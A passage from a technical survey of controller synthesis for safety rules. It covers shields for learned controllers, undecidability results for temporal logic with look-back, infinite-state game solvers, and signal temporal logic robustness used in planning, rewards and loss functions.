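| 2 | 15 | 15 or less | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | any | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 or more | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | only 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Only the last proposal breaks the rule. At step 5, y must be exactly 10, because the low x at step 4 requires it to be at least 10 and the current x requires it to be at most 10. The shield with all winning moves corrects only this output. The single-strategy shield also overrides the first two proposals, which were safe, because they do not match the combination its strategy had picked.

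In plain LTL, a single-strategy shield would fix every output, making the learned controller unnecessary. When the formula includes numbers, the learned controller keeps some freedom. At step 1, for example, it could have proposed any value from 10 to 15 without interference. A single strategy is also easier to obtain, since any LTL synthesis tool can supply one, whereas computing all winning moves takes longer and sometimes never finishes. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that engineers may want a more intrusive shield for especially critical tasks. But both kinds enforce the formula completely, so the extra interventions don't prevent any further violations of it.

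Skipping rows during the abstraction can also make the shield intervene unnecessarily. Suppose the tool has dropped the class x ≤ 8, and the shield treats all low inputs like x = 9. If x = 0 and the previous x was high, the rule allows any y. A proposal of y = 2 produces the combination "y ≤ 9 and y > x", which is impossible for x = 9, so the shield rejects it and might output 0 instead. The rule still holds, but the shield has replaced a safe action. Engineers who want the fewest interventions must compute every row as well as every winning move.

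When a shield intervenes, it usually has many safe numbers to choose from. If the rule allows 10 to 15 and the learned controller proposes 40, the natural replacement is 15. Rodríguez and colleagues get this result by adding a preference for values close to the proposal, which the solver follows as far as the rule permits. A closest safe value always exists for integers, but it may not for real numbers. If the rule requires y > 9 and the controller proposes 9, then 9.1 is safe, but 9.01 is closer, and there is always a safe value closer still, so the engineer has to set a tolerance.

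Sometimes a value other than the closest one is better. In the engine example, any error between −0.2 and 0.2 satisfies the rule for power mode. Wu and colleagues point out that the signal in a real engine should be steady, so they designed their shield to favor a value close to the average of the last few outputs.

### How fast the shields respond

Rodríguez and colleagues compared their shields with the earlier design on the 13 specifications that Wu and colleagues had used, which include rules for engines, cruise control, drones and water tanks. Their shield took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce an output, while the earlier one took 0.557. When their shield also had to find the value closest to the proposal, the average rose to about 0.171 milliseconds.

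The Boolean step, in which the shield decides whether to intervene, took about 0.21 microseconds, compared with 0.47 for the earlier design. The unit given with the detailed results would make both figures ten times larger, but the smaller figures fit the response time of less than a microsecond that Wu and colleagues report for outputs that need no correction. The ratio is the same either way. Rodríguez and colleagues do not say that both shields ran on the same computer, so hardware may explain part of the difference.

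Both designs are easily fast enough for a car whose controller acts ten times a second, so the range of rules they can handle matters more. The method of Wu and colleagues covers only linear constraints on real numbers, not integers, so it could enforce d ≥ 2v but not d ≥ v²/(2b). It also uses a combination involving both inputs and outputs only if the shield can produce it for every input. This would exclude "y ≥ 10 and y ≤ x", which has no solution when x = 9, even though the rule in the example requires this combination whenever a high x follows a low one. Boolean abstraction avoids the problem by determining what is possible for each class of input separately.

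### Replacing the solver with precomputed functions

Besides taking time, a solver called at every intervention may fail to finish on a small onboard computer, and it may return different numbers for the same question, which makes the system harder to test. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) moves this work to the design stage. A tool derives a function for each class of input and each combination that the Boolean controller may choose. Each function, called a Skolem function, takes the input and returns a suitable output. Deriving these functions automatically is called functional synthesis.

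In the integer example, suppose x ≥ 10 and the controller has chosen "y ≥ 10 and y ≤ x". The function "always return 10" satisfies this choice. If the engineer prefers the largest safe output, the tool can derive "return x" instead. The engineer can swap one function for the other without repeating the synthesis, because the Boolean controller behaves the same with either.

The team tested this on a version of the rule with 2 in place of 10. Producing an output took an average of 169 microseconds with a solver and 2.9 microseconds with precomputed functions. On a set of larger specifications, the functions were 50 to 60 times faster than the solver. They always gave the same output for the same input, whereas 2% to 15% of the solver's outputs differed from the expected pattern.

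The gain in total response time was much smaller. Finding the class of the input took 28 milliseconds on average, more than 160 times as long as the solver call that the functions replaced. The team considers this step easy to speed up, since their program tried the classes one after another. The tool that derives the functions accepts only linear arithmetic, so the bus rule would have to use its linear guard.

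### Solving the Boolean game

Removing the numbers leaves an ordinary LTL synthesis problem. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that any algorithm for this problem takes doubly exponential time on the hardest formulas. Many practical formulas are much easier, and an annual competition measures how many of them the tools can solve. The 2025 competition had 1,586 problems and allowed 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory for each. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297, and the runner-up, SemML, solved 1,295.

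General-purpose AI models have since overtaken these tools. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a large reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before answering) reads the specification and writes a circuit in the hardware language Verilog. A model checker examines all possible runs of the circuit. If a run violates the specification, the reasoning model receives that run and tries again. If the specification is unrealizable, the reasoning model has to write a strategy with which the environment always forces a violation, and the model checker verifies that strategy too.

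OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 (92%) after up to two rounds of repair, while ltlsynt solved 82%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193 at the first attempt, fewer than the specialized tools, but passed them with 1,355 after repairs. These results depended on lengthy reasoning, and with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 problems at the first attempt. In an earlier test in 2026, GPT-5 solved 229, but that test used smaller reasoning budgets, gave the model no failed runs to learn from and left out unrealizable specifications.

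The model checker rejects faulty circuits, so these results are trustworthy even though the model's reasoning comes with no guarantee. The real scores may be higher, since the model checker ran out of time on many of the remaining circuits. But the competition problems are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The researchers removed names and comments from the specifications because these could reveal the answers. The two methods also had different resources. A single call to GPT-5.5 on a hard problem took about four minutes, but it ran on the provider's hardware, without the competition's memory limit.

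The researchers also tried a harder task, in which one circuit has to work for any number of clients, such as devices that share a connection. No algorithm can solve this task in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on about 38 of 57 such problems, but the model checker could test only particular numbers of clients, so the circuits are not guaranteed to work for larger numbers. A rule that should hold for any number of school buses would have the same problem.

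Because Boolean abstraction produces plain LTL, a reasoning model could replace Strix in building a shield for rules about numbers. It would produce one winning strategy rather than the full set of winning moves, so the shield would be the more intrusive kind. It would also speed up only the LTL step, which is already fast compared with the abstraction. For the specification with the 12-atom group, Rodríguez and Sánchez needed almost two hours to abstract that group alone and about five seconds to check realizability.

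## Rules that compare values at different times

Many safety rules compare the present with the past. For example, a car should not accelerate much harder than it did a moment ago, and a robot should not go straight back to a place it has just left. The laws of motion also relate values at different times. Expressing such comparisons in LTL modulo theories requires atoms that can use values from different steps, but if these are allowed, no algorithm can decide for every rule whether it is realizable.

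### The look-back operator

The look-back operator, ◁, gives a variable's value one step earlier. If *a* is a car's acceleration, the rule G(a ≤ ◁a + 1) lets it rise by at most 1 m/s² per step. A run with accelerations 0, 1, 2 and 4 violates the rule at step 4, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. Step 1 has no earlier value, so a logic needs a convention for that case. *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (Winkler, 2025) counts an atom as true if it looks back beyond the start. To look two steps back, an engineer can add a variable m that always equals ◁a, so that ◁m is the acceleration from two steps ago.

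A rule can refer to an earlier value or to whether a condition held earlier. *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, by Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues, defines a logic that can express both. Its operator Y, for "yesterday", applies to a whole formula, so Y(v > 10) means that the speed v was above 10 at the previous step. A controller can store that fact in a single bit. The formula v > ◁v means that the speed is higher than it was at the previous step. To check it, the controller has to store the previous speed, which may have infinitely many possible values.

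The rule about not returning to a place needs only the simpler kind of memory, while the acceleration rule needs the actual number. If an engineer divides the floor into a fixed number of regions, the controller only has to remember which ones the robot was in recently. Plain LTL can express the first rule once each region has its own atom.

Comparisons across steps also let formulas express patterns over time that plain LTL cannot. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* proves this with the example "p is true at every second step, whatever happens in between", which no plain LTL formula can express. With look-back, a formula can define a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step, and require p whenever the counter is even.

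### How a formula can simulate a computer

A counter machine is a very simple computer with two counters, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, and a numbered list of instructions. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter. The other kind jumps to a given line if a counter is 0, and otherwise subtracts 1 from it and continues. These machines can carry out any computation, so no procedure can decide for every machine whether it will ever halt.

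Here is a machine with counters p and q, both starting at 0:

- Line 1: add 1 to p.
- Line 2: if q is 0, go to line 1. Otherwise subtract 1 from q.
- Line 3: halt.

A specification can describe this machine using three outputs, p, q and *line*. XG means "at every step from the second onwards".

| Part of the specification | Formula |
|---|---|
| Start | p = 0 ∧ q = 0 ∧ line = 1 |
| After line 1 | XG(◁line = 1 → (p = ◁p + 1 ∧ q = ◁q ∧ line = 2)) |
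| After line 2, if q was 0 | XG((◁line = 2 ∧ ◁q = 0) → (p = ◁p ∧ q = ◁q ∧ line = 1)) |
| After line 2, if q was above 0 | XG((◁line = 2 ∧ ◁q > 0) → (p = ◁p ∧ q = ◁q − 1 ∧ line = 3)) |
| Safety rule | G(line ≠ 3) |

The formulas determine all three outputs at every step, so the controller can obey them only by writing out the machine's computation. The values of (line, p, q) are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0) and so on. This machine never reaches line 3, so the specification is realizable. If the machine did halt, the controller would have to break one of the rules.

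The same translation works for every counter machine, so a tool that could always decide whether such a specification is realizable could also decide whether any given counter machine halts, which is impossible. Each atom refers to values at most one step back, but the formulas carry p forward from step to step, and p can grow without limit.

Limiting the length of the computation does not always make the problem decidable. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) uses a similar translation in which the machine stops after a set number of steps. For any particular limit, a tool can find the answer by running the machine. But no procedure can decide in general whether one controller works for every limit.

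Removing addition does not help either, at least for integers. *Realizability Problem for Constraint LTL* (Bhaskar and Praveen, 2022) allows formulas only to compare numbers, using "less than" and "equal". In the proof, the environment runs the machine by choosing x, the system chooses y, and the value of a counter is x − y. The system normally keeps y fixed. When the machine adds 1, the formula can require x to rise, but not by exactly 1, so the system has to detect when the environment raises x by more. If the environment moves x from 4 to 6, the system wins by playing y = 5, which lies strictly between them. If the environment correctly moves x from 4 to 5, there is no integer in between, so the system cannot win this way.

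The trick fails with rational numbers, because there is always another number between any two, such as 4.5 between 4 and 5. Bhaskar and Praveen prove that realizability is decidable for rules that only compare rational numbers. They also prove it for integers if the rule compares only the system's own values across steps. The rule G(a ≤ ◁a), under which a car never accelerates harder than in the step before, meets that condition if the controller chooses *a* from the integers. A rule comparing a pedestrian's speed with their earlier speed does not, because the environment chooses both values.

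### "Always y exceeds the previous x"

Decidability is a property of a class of formulas, and some formulas in an undecidable class can be easy. For example, if the system controls y, it can satisfy G(y > ◁x) by always setting y to ◁x + 1, although Kim and colleagues give this as a formula for which synthesis is undecidable. The formula does fall outside the simplest decidable fragment, which has no look-back.

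Kim and colleagues cite Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023), *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)*, for this example. That paper covers satisfiability over finite runs, not synthesis. For formulas that compare values across steps, a search will eventually find a satisfying run if one exists, but otherwise it may continue forever. Geatti and colleagues added a rule for abandoning hopeless branches of the search and proved that, with this rule, the search always stops for five classes of formulas.

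Geatti and colleagues' method summarizes what the past implies about the current values. Suppose x starts below 0 and y starts at 1. At every step y must increase and x must not, until the two are equal. They can never become equal, but a simple search would keep trying longer runs. After one step, the summary is "x < 0 and y > 1". After two steps it is the same, so further steps cannot add anything new and the search can stop. If a formula produces only finitely many different summaries, Geatti and colleagues say that it has finite memory, and the search is certain to end.

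One of the five classes consists of formulas with bounded look-back. If every two values that appear in the same atom are linked, the resulting chains must stay below a fixed length, however long the run is. G(y > ◁x) links the second y to the first x, the third y to the second x, and so on. These links never join up, so every chain has length one. G(x > ◁x) links each x to the next, so the chain grows with the run. Links between values required to be equal do not count towards the length, since both ends hold the same number.

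### Synthesis over finite runs

Winkler extended several of these results from satisfiability to synthesis, again for finite runs. The table assumes linear arithmetic.

| Restriction | Example | Satisfiability | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison across steps | G(x + y > 0) | decidable | decidable |
| Only the operators "eventually" and "next" | XF(x > ◁x + 2) | decidable | not covered |
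| Bounded look-back | G(y > ◁x) | decidable | decidable |
| Real numbers, with variables compared only to each other or to constants | G(x > ◁x) | decidable | decidable |
| Integers, with only equality, comparison to constants, and remainders | G(x = ◁x ∧ y is a multiple of 3) | decidable | decidable |

The satisfiability results for the last two rows are slightly broader, because the restriction applies only to conditions that an "until" or "always" can repeat.

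Winkler's procedure works backwards from the goal. In one example, Alice runs a computing task in the cloud and wants a day off. Each day the cloud system sets x, the resources that the task uses, and then Alice sets a limit y. Today's limit has to exceed tomorrow's use, which Alice expects to be at most 2 units higher than today's. The procedure first finds the values that guarantee success one step later, which are those with y > x + 2. It then checks whether Alice can always reach such values. She can, because she chooses y after seeing x. If x is 3 today, a limit of 6 is enough.

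Winkler proves that any strategy the procedure finds is correct. But outside the decidable fragments, the procedure may never stop, even for rules that are easy to satisfy. Suppose the environment picks a number u at the start, x counts up from 0, and the system only has to remember u until x reaches it. An obvious strategy works for every u, but there is no upper limit on how many steps it takes. The procedure searches for strategies of one step, then two, then three, and so on, so it never finds one that covers every u. Winkler had not yet implemented the procedure.

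The restriction to finite runs matters for safety rules because, in Winkler's version of synthesis, the system decides when the run ends and the formula needs to be true only at that point. A system could satisfy "never pass the bus" by ending the run at the first step. Adding a goal makes the rule meaningful, as in "reach the depot and never pass the bus on the way", but a shield has to work for as long as the car is driving.

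The laws of motion for the school bus rule also fall outside all these fragments. If the controller acts ten times a second, the distance to the stopping point roughly follows the law d = ◁d − 0.1 × ◁v. This law links each distance to the previous one in an endless chain, and it uses subtraction, which the fragments in the last two rows of the table exclude.

### Predicting the next value

Kim and colleagues avoid look-back by applying the laws of motion in advance. In their example, a point on a line is at position x at each step and the controller chooses a move a, so the next position is x + a. With look-back, this law is written G(x = ◁x + ◁a).

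A rule that the point must never go below 0 doesn't need to refer to earlier values. G(x + a ≥ 0), where x is the point's position and a is its next move, forbids any move that would take the point below 0. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified rule that forbids a point below 1 from making a move below −1. Their simplified rule is too weak, since a point at 0.5 could still move by −0.8 and end up at −0.3.

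Their main example is a rule against going in circles. They divide the line into regions, and once the point has been in a region, it must stay out of that region for the next *i* steps. Taken literally, this also forbids the point to stay where it is, so it has to change region at every step. The rule itself only requires remembering regions, but the controller also has to know how its moves affect the region, and that depends on the law of motion. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the law with one statement for each region r:

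G((x + a) ∈ r → X(x ∈ r))

For example, let region A run from 0 up to 10 and region B from 10 up to 20. If x = 8 and a = 5, then x + a = 13, which is in B, so the next position must be in B. Each atom now uses values from a single step. The operator X carries only a truth value forward, so Boolean abstraction can process the formula.

Their theorem gives two conditions for removing look-back in this way. The current values must fully determine the next values of the variables in question, so the dynamics must be known and deterministic. The variables must also be "isolated", which in the proof means that the rest of the formula never compares them with other variables, so v < 10 is allowed but v < w is not. Other inputs, such as a wind sensor's reading, may remain unpredictable. Kim and colleagues call the formulas that can be rewritten without look-back the anticipation fragment, and conclude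 that realizability is decidable for this fragment.

The rewriting loses information because the new formula specifies only the region where the point will land. Suppose the point starts at 9, can move by at most 4 and must change region at every step. Under the exact law, it can alternate between 9 and 13 forever. Under the rewritten law, a move from 9 to 13 guarantees only that the point lands in B. The environment can then place it at 15, where no move of 4 or less leads out of B. A tool would therefore report that the rewritten rule is unrealizable, although a controller for the original rule exists.

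A controller built for the rewritten rule also satisfies the original, because every motion that obeys the exact law also obeys the rewritten one. However, the rewriting must make some realizable rules unrealizable, as the counter machine shows. The machine can be encoded so that the environment holds the two counters, the system chooses whether each changes by −1, 0 or 1, and the formula tests only whether a counter is 0. This encoding meets both conditions of the theorem, so if the rewriting always preserved realizability, it would solve the halting problem. The decidability result therefore holds for the rewritten formula, but not always for the original.

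A good choice of regions can make the loss harmless. For the school bus rule, a useful region is "the car can still stop", or d ≥ v²/(2b). Suppose b = 4 m/s² and the car is 15 metres from the stopping point, travelling at 10 m/s. It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it has 2.5 metres to spare. After half a second of full braking, it has travelled 4.5 metres and slowed to 8 m/s. It now needs 8 of the remaining 10.5 metres, which still leaves 2.5 metres to spare. Wherever the car is within this region, full braking keeps it there, so the controller does not need to remember the exact position. This atom combines d and v, so the theorem does not cover it, although Kim and colleagues expect that their method can be extended to such cases. The prediction also assumes that the car can brake at the rate b, which might not be true on an icy road.

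### Tools that may never finish

Another option is to keep the full language and accept that a tool may run forever on some inputs. Temporal stream logic, which Bernd Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced in 2019, provides memory through updates. The update [m ↢ v] stores the current speed in a cell m, which the controller can read at the next step. If the controller does this at every step, v ≤ m + 1 compares the new speed with the old one. In the original logic, functions have no fixed meaning, and a synthesized program has to work whatever they compute. A later version lets engineers use ordinary arithmetic, and synthesis is undecidable for both versions.

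Tools for this logic have had trouble with loops that have no fixed limit on their length, such as "keep moving left until you reach the wall". According to Maderbacher and Bloem, Raboniel cannot handle such loops, and Temos can handle only those that repeat a single statement. Newer tools translate the formula into a game with infinitely many states and try to solve the game directly.

Solving a game by working backwards may never end if the game has infinitely many states. For example, suppose a water tank loses 1 litre per step and cannot be refilled, and any level below 1 litre is unsafe. A tool working backwards first marks levels below 1 as lost, then those below 2, then those below 3. If the tank has no maximum size, this continues forever. A person can see at once that every level is lost, because the water keeps falling. Acceleration is a technique for finding such arguments automatically,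 so that a tool can replace infinitely many steps with one.

In *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*, Heim and Dimitrova (2026) build complicated arguments of this kind from simple ones. In one of their games, the system has to bring y down to 0. It can always lower y when x is 0 or less, but each time it does so, the environment may reset x to any number. While x is positive, the environment can prevent the system from lowering y, but the system can then lower x. The system wins because at each step either y falls, or y stays the same and x falls. Earlier tools could not find this argument because they searched for the whole of it at once, whereas Heim and Dimitrova combine an argument about y with one about x.

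They also reuse arguments within a game. One of their examples requires the same argument roughly 200 times, with a slightly different number each time. Their method works out the argument once and then fills in the numbers. They added both techniques to their open-source tool, Issy, which then solved games that no existing tool could.

Maderbacher and Bloem study a related problem, in which one controller must work for every value of a parameter. In their main example, a robot moves along a track from *min* to *max* and must keep visiting both ends, while wind may push it one step either way. Their tool, Prasanva, first solves the problem for a few specific tracks, then looks for a general program that fits all the solutions. It then tries to prove that this program works for every track. If the proof fails for some track, it solves that case too and tries again.

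The example shows why the proof is needed. The robot must not overshoot the left end, so before moving left, the correct program checks whether the robot will be at *min* + 1 or beyond. The first two tracks ran from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, where *min* + 1 equals *max* − 1, and the tool guessed *max* − 1. The attempted proof failed for a track from −4 to 0. After solving that case, the tool found the correct condition and proved that it works for every track.

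Maderbacher and Bloem tested Prasanva on 31 problems, with a five-minute limit for each. In these problems, robots pass through gates or collect tokens on a grid, and factories distribute materials.

| Tool | Controllers built |
|---|---|
| Prasanva | 29 of 31 |
| sweap | 2 of the 29 problems it supports |
| Issy | 0 of 31, though it showed that one problem was realizable |

Prasanva failed on a problem that combined a gate with wind because it could not construct a proof of progress for a robot that sometimes has to move away from its target. It also ran out of time on a four-dimensional grid before solving even one specific case.

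These results probably make the other tools look weaker than they are. Maderbacher and Bloem designed the problems for parameterized synthesis, which is what Prasanva does. The other tools had to treat each parameter as a number that the environment picks at the start. The test also used a version of Issy from before Heim and Dimitrova added their 2026 techniques.

The problems also differ from typical shielding tasks because each includes a goal that the system has to reach repeatedly, and proving progress towards such goals is a large part of the difficulty. A rule such as "never pass the bus" has no such goal. However, Prasanva requires integer parameters and was designed for linear arithmetic, so it could not produce a single controller for the guard d ≥ v²/(2b) that works for every braking rate b.

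## Deadlines and safety margins in signal temporal logic

Control engineers often write rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004 for monitoring physical systems. A signal is a real-valued quantity that changes over time, such as a car's speed. STL puts a time interval on each temporal operator. G[0,3] means "at all times in the next 3 seconds", and F[0,10] means "at some time in the next 10 seconds". The formula p U[0,10] q means that q must become true within 10 seconds and p must hold until then. The water tank's three-second rule needed a chain of "next" operators that got longer as the controller's clock got faster. In STL it is written G[0,3] closed at any clock speed.

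STL also assigns each run a number called its robustness, which measures how far the run is from breaking the rule, or how badly it breaks it. A positive value means that the run satisfies the rule and a negative value that it violates it. A value of exactly 0 leaves the question open. The calculation starts with the atoms and works outwards:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| atom x ≥ c | x − c, using the value of x at time t |
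| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always, G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| eventually, F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ between t + a and t + b |

Suppose a rule requires two vehicles to always be at least 2 metres apart, and the distance d in one run is 5, 3 and then 2.4 metres. The atom d ≥ 2 has robustness 3, 1 and 0.4 at the three steps. "Always" takes the smallest value, so the run has robustness 0.4. If the distance sensor is wrong by less than 0.4 metres, the run still satisfies the rule.

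The formula F[0,4](v ≤ 0.1) requires a car to slow to 0.1 m/s or less within 4 seconds. If its lowest speed in that time is 2 m/s, the robustness is −1.9. If it stops completely, the robustness is 0.1 whether it took one second or four, because robustness here measures the margin in speed, not in time.

### What one number hides

Because the robustness of an "always" formula depends only on the worst moment, very different runs can get the same score. Suppose a car must always stay at least 2 metres behind the one ahead. One car follows at distances of 5, 3, 2.4, 4 and 6 metres, and another stays 2.4 metres behind for all five steps. Both runs have robustness 0.4, but the first car has so little room for error at only one step, so its average margin is 2.08 metres, compared with 0.4 for the second.

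A plain average would create a worse problem, because it can be positive even when one distance breaks the rule. With a required minimum of 2 metres, distances of 1, 5 and 6 metres give an average margin of 2 metres, although the first is too short. Researchers have designed more careful measures based on averages, including discrete average space robustness and arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, both cited in *Distributed Sequential Receding Horizon Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023).

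Robustness also depends on the choice of units. If a rule limits both distance and speed, a run might have 0.4 metres and 0.2 m/s to spare, which gives a robustness of 0.2. With speed in km/h, the second margin becomes 0.72 and the robustness rises to 0.4. In the school bus rule, atoms such as *signal* have no natural margin, so an engineer has to pick a number for "on" and "off", and that choice can determine the robustness of the whole rule.

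### Planning over a short horizon

One way to build a controller from an STL formula is to treat the formula as a constraint on a plan. At each step, a program measures the system's state and searches for a sequence of actions that a model of the system predicts will satisfy the formula over the next few seconds or hours. It carries out only the first action, then measures and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

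Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017) automated the translation in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. For each atom and each step of the plan, their program adds a variable that must equal 1 if the atom holds at that step and 0 otherwise. Linear inequalities then connect these variables as the formula connects the atoms. The atoms must be linear, so the bus rule would again need its linear guard. The formula no longer contains "next" operators, but the solver's problem still grows with the number of steps. A clock that runs ten times faster needs ten times as many variables to cover the same three seconds.

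Most of the difficulty comes from choices. "Always stay 2 metres behind the car ahead" involves no choice. Raman and colleagues prove that formulas built only from linear atoms, "and" and "always" need no 0-or-1 variables if the rest of the planning problem is convex, which makes them much easier to solve. "Pass the obstacle on the left or the right" requires a choice of side, and "reach the goal within 10 seconds" requires a choice of when to arrive.

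The main example is a heating system that must keep a room comfortable whenever somebody is in it. The program planned 12 hours ahead in half-hour steps. Setting up the problem, which needs to be done only once, took 4.1 seconds, and solving it took 0.15 seconds. In a separate test with a more complicated formula, the solver took 0.2 seconds to satisfy the formula and almost four minutes to satisfy it with a margin of 0.1.

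For a rule that a time-bounded condition must always hold, Raman and colleagues prove that under this method the system obeys the rule forever if the program finds a plan at every step and predicts all outside influences exactly. Weather forecasts may be accurate enough for controlling heating, but a car's program cannot predict other drivers exactly. If no plan satisfies every rule, the planner needs a fallback, such as breaking the least important rule, as in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

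A solver can also fail because there are too many choices to search. Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026) tested this with simulated wheeled robots in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*. Each robot had to visit a charging station, then reach a goal within twelve steps, while avoiding an obstacle and the other robots. A standard solver found a plan in all ten attempts with three robots, but in only one of ten attempts with eight robots, each limited to almost three hours.

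Their own method first fixes all the choices, including which station each robot uses and when, and then solves the much simpler problem that remains. If that fails, it tries the next combination, in order of how promising each looks in a rough solution. It found a plan for eight robots in 134.5 seconds. Any plan it returns satisfies the formula in the model. But each plan covers only 10 seconds of motion, and even the quickest took 13 seconds to compute, so the method as tested is too slow for replanning while the robots are moving.

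### Robustness as a reward

Unlike planning, reinforcement learning can work without a model of the system. Robustness seems a natural reward because it distinguishes a near miss from a serious violation. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) used robustness to teach a program three German motorway rules. A car must keep a safe distance, must not drive faster than the traffic to its left except in congestion, and must stay in the rightmost lane at a "no overtaking" sign.

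A conventional planner proposed trajectories covering the next 2 seconds. That is too short for some situations. For example, a car overtaking a long truck just before a sign may detect the sign too late to move back. The team therefore trained a neural network to estimate future robustness, and the planner used these estimates to choose between trajectories. They trained the network separately for each rule, using 100 recorded motorway scenes to which they had added the signs.

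With a sign at 300 metres, the network's estimates began to fall at about 230 metres. They fell earlier in the left lane, where a car needs more time to move over. A planner without the network reacted at 250 metres. This comparison favours the network because it received the distance to a sign from 100 metres away, while the other planner could detect signs only from 50 metres. For the safe-distance rule, the network learned to predict later rewards well, but the average reward fell from about 300 to 150 early in training. Its estimates for the rule about traffic to the left remained unstable. Huang and colleagues report training curves and maps of the estimates but no violation rates, so their results do not show how often the cars obeyed the rules.

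Even when training on this reward succeeds, the controller only tends to obey the rule. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) warn that maximizing expected robustness can favour a controller that often breaks the rule. For example, suppose one controller always keeps a margin of 0.2, while another has a margin of 10 in 20% of its runs and breaks the rule by 1 in the rest. The second has the higher average margin, 1.2, though it breaks the rule in 80% of its runs.

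Robustness also depends on the past, whereas standard learning algorithms need a reward that depends only on the current situation. For example, whether a car has met a 10-second deadline depends on what it did over the past 10 seconds. Storing all recent observations solves this but becomes impractical for long time windows. Bozkurt and colleagues instead translate the formula into an automaton with a clock. The automaton tracks only the unfinished obligations and how long they have been running. They prove that a controller that achieves the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1. In their simulations, controllers trained this way satisfied long rules more often than those trained on robustness, but training is not guaranteed to reach the maximum.

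Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) take another approach in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They first compute a "tube", a region that moves and changes size over time, such that every path inside it satisfies the formula. The reward is highest at the centre of the tube and negative outside it, so the controller needs only its position and the time as inputs. Training again encourages the controller to stay inside the tube but does not guarantee that it will. The tube's timing is also fixed in advance, which suits a delivery robot better than a car that must react whenever a bus turns on its signals.

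### Robustness as a loss

A third method adjusts a path or a neural network directly by calculating how each small change would affect robustness. This requires a smooth function, but the minimum and maximum in the definition of robustness are not smooth. The score for "always" also depends only on the worst moment, so improving any other moment doesn't change it.

*GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) replaces the minimum with a smooth version in which every moment has some effect on the result. A parameter γ controls the amount of smoothing. With γ = 0.5, the smooth minimum of the margins is 0.25 for the car that came within 2.4 metres once and −0.40 for the car that stayed there. The smooth version therefore separates two runs to which ordinary robustness gives the same score, but it gives the second run a negative score even though that run satisfies the rule. With γ = 0.05,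 the second car's score is 0.32, close to the true value of 0.4.

Chevallier and colleagues proved two facts about their scoring function in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The first is that the signal satisfies the rule if the function's limit as γ approaches 0 is positive, and violates it if the limit is negative. The second is that the formula for the function's derivative, which guides the adjustments, is correct. Isabelle then generated the code, which avoids mistakes from writing it by hand. Unlike earlier tools for learning, GradSTL covers all of STL and accepts measurements taken at irregular times.

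In one case study, a simulated medical robot had 50 seconds to collect medicine from a cabinet, give it to a patient in bed and return to its dock. It had to spend 5 seconds at the cabinet and 5 at the bed, obey a speed limit and avoid the furniture. The initial path was a series of straight lines, some of which ran through obstacles. After 500 rounds of adjustment, the path satisfied the formula.

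The proofs cover the scoring but don't guarantee that training will succeed. This matters little for a single finished path, because anyone can calculate its exact robustness before the robot moves. A neural network that produces a new path for each situation would need this check for every path. The score also covers only the 50 sampled points, so a path could clip a table between two of them. The team reduced this risk by sampling more often near obstacles.

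### STL and LTL modulo theories

Raman and colleagues point out that, for signals sampled in discrete time, STL is formally equivalent to LTL once seconds become steps and each numerical atom becomes a true-or-false variable. In practice, the two logics differ in what engineers can write conveniently and what tools do with the resulting formulas.

LTL modulo theories counts steps, so its formulas describe only the moments at which the controller takes measurements. STL formulas can also describe the time in between. If the distance between two vehicles changes at no more than 15.65 m/s (35 mph) and the controller measures it every 0.1 seconds, the distance could fall almost 0.8 metres below two consecutive measurements and recover between them. A robustness of at least 0.8 metres at the measured moments therefore rules out a violation in between.

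Robustness in signal temporal logic ranks the runs that satisfy a formula, whereas LTL modulo theories does not. This ranking lets a planner look for a run with a comfortable margin and lets a learning program improve gradually.

STL planners usually work with finite-horizon formulas, which can be checked on a run of fixed length. "Remain stopped until released" has no fixed horizon, because the bus may stand there for an hour. Cutting the run short can also weaken a rule. Under GradSTL's definition, if a robot must stay somewhere for 5 seconds but the signal ends after 1 second, only that second is checked.

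Reactive synthesis treats the environment as an opponent, while STL planners usually plan for one predicted future. However, *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) plans for the worst disturbance within given limits, and *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (2024) looks for the largest set of disturbances that a controller can withstand. In *Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) do treat the environment as an opponent, but only over a finite horizon. They search for environment behaviour that defeats a proposed controller, and use each example to discard as many other controllers as possible.

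### Decidable parts of STL

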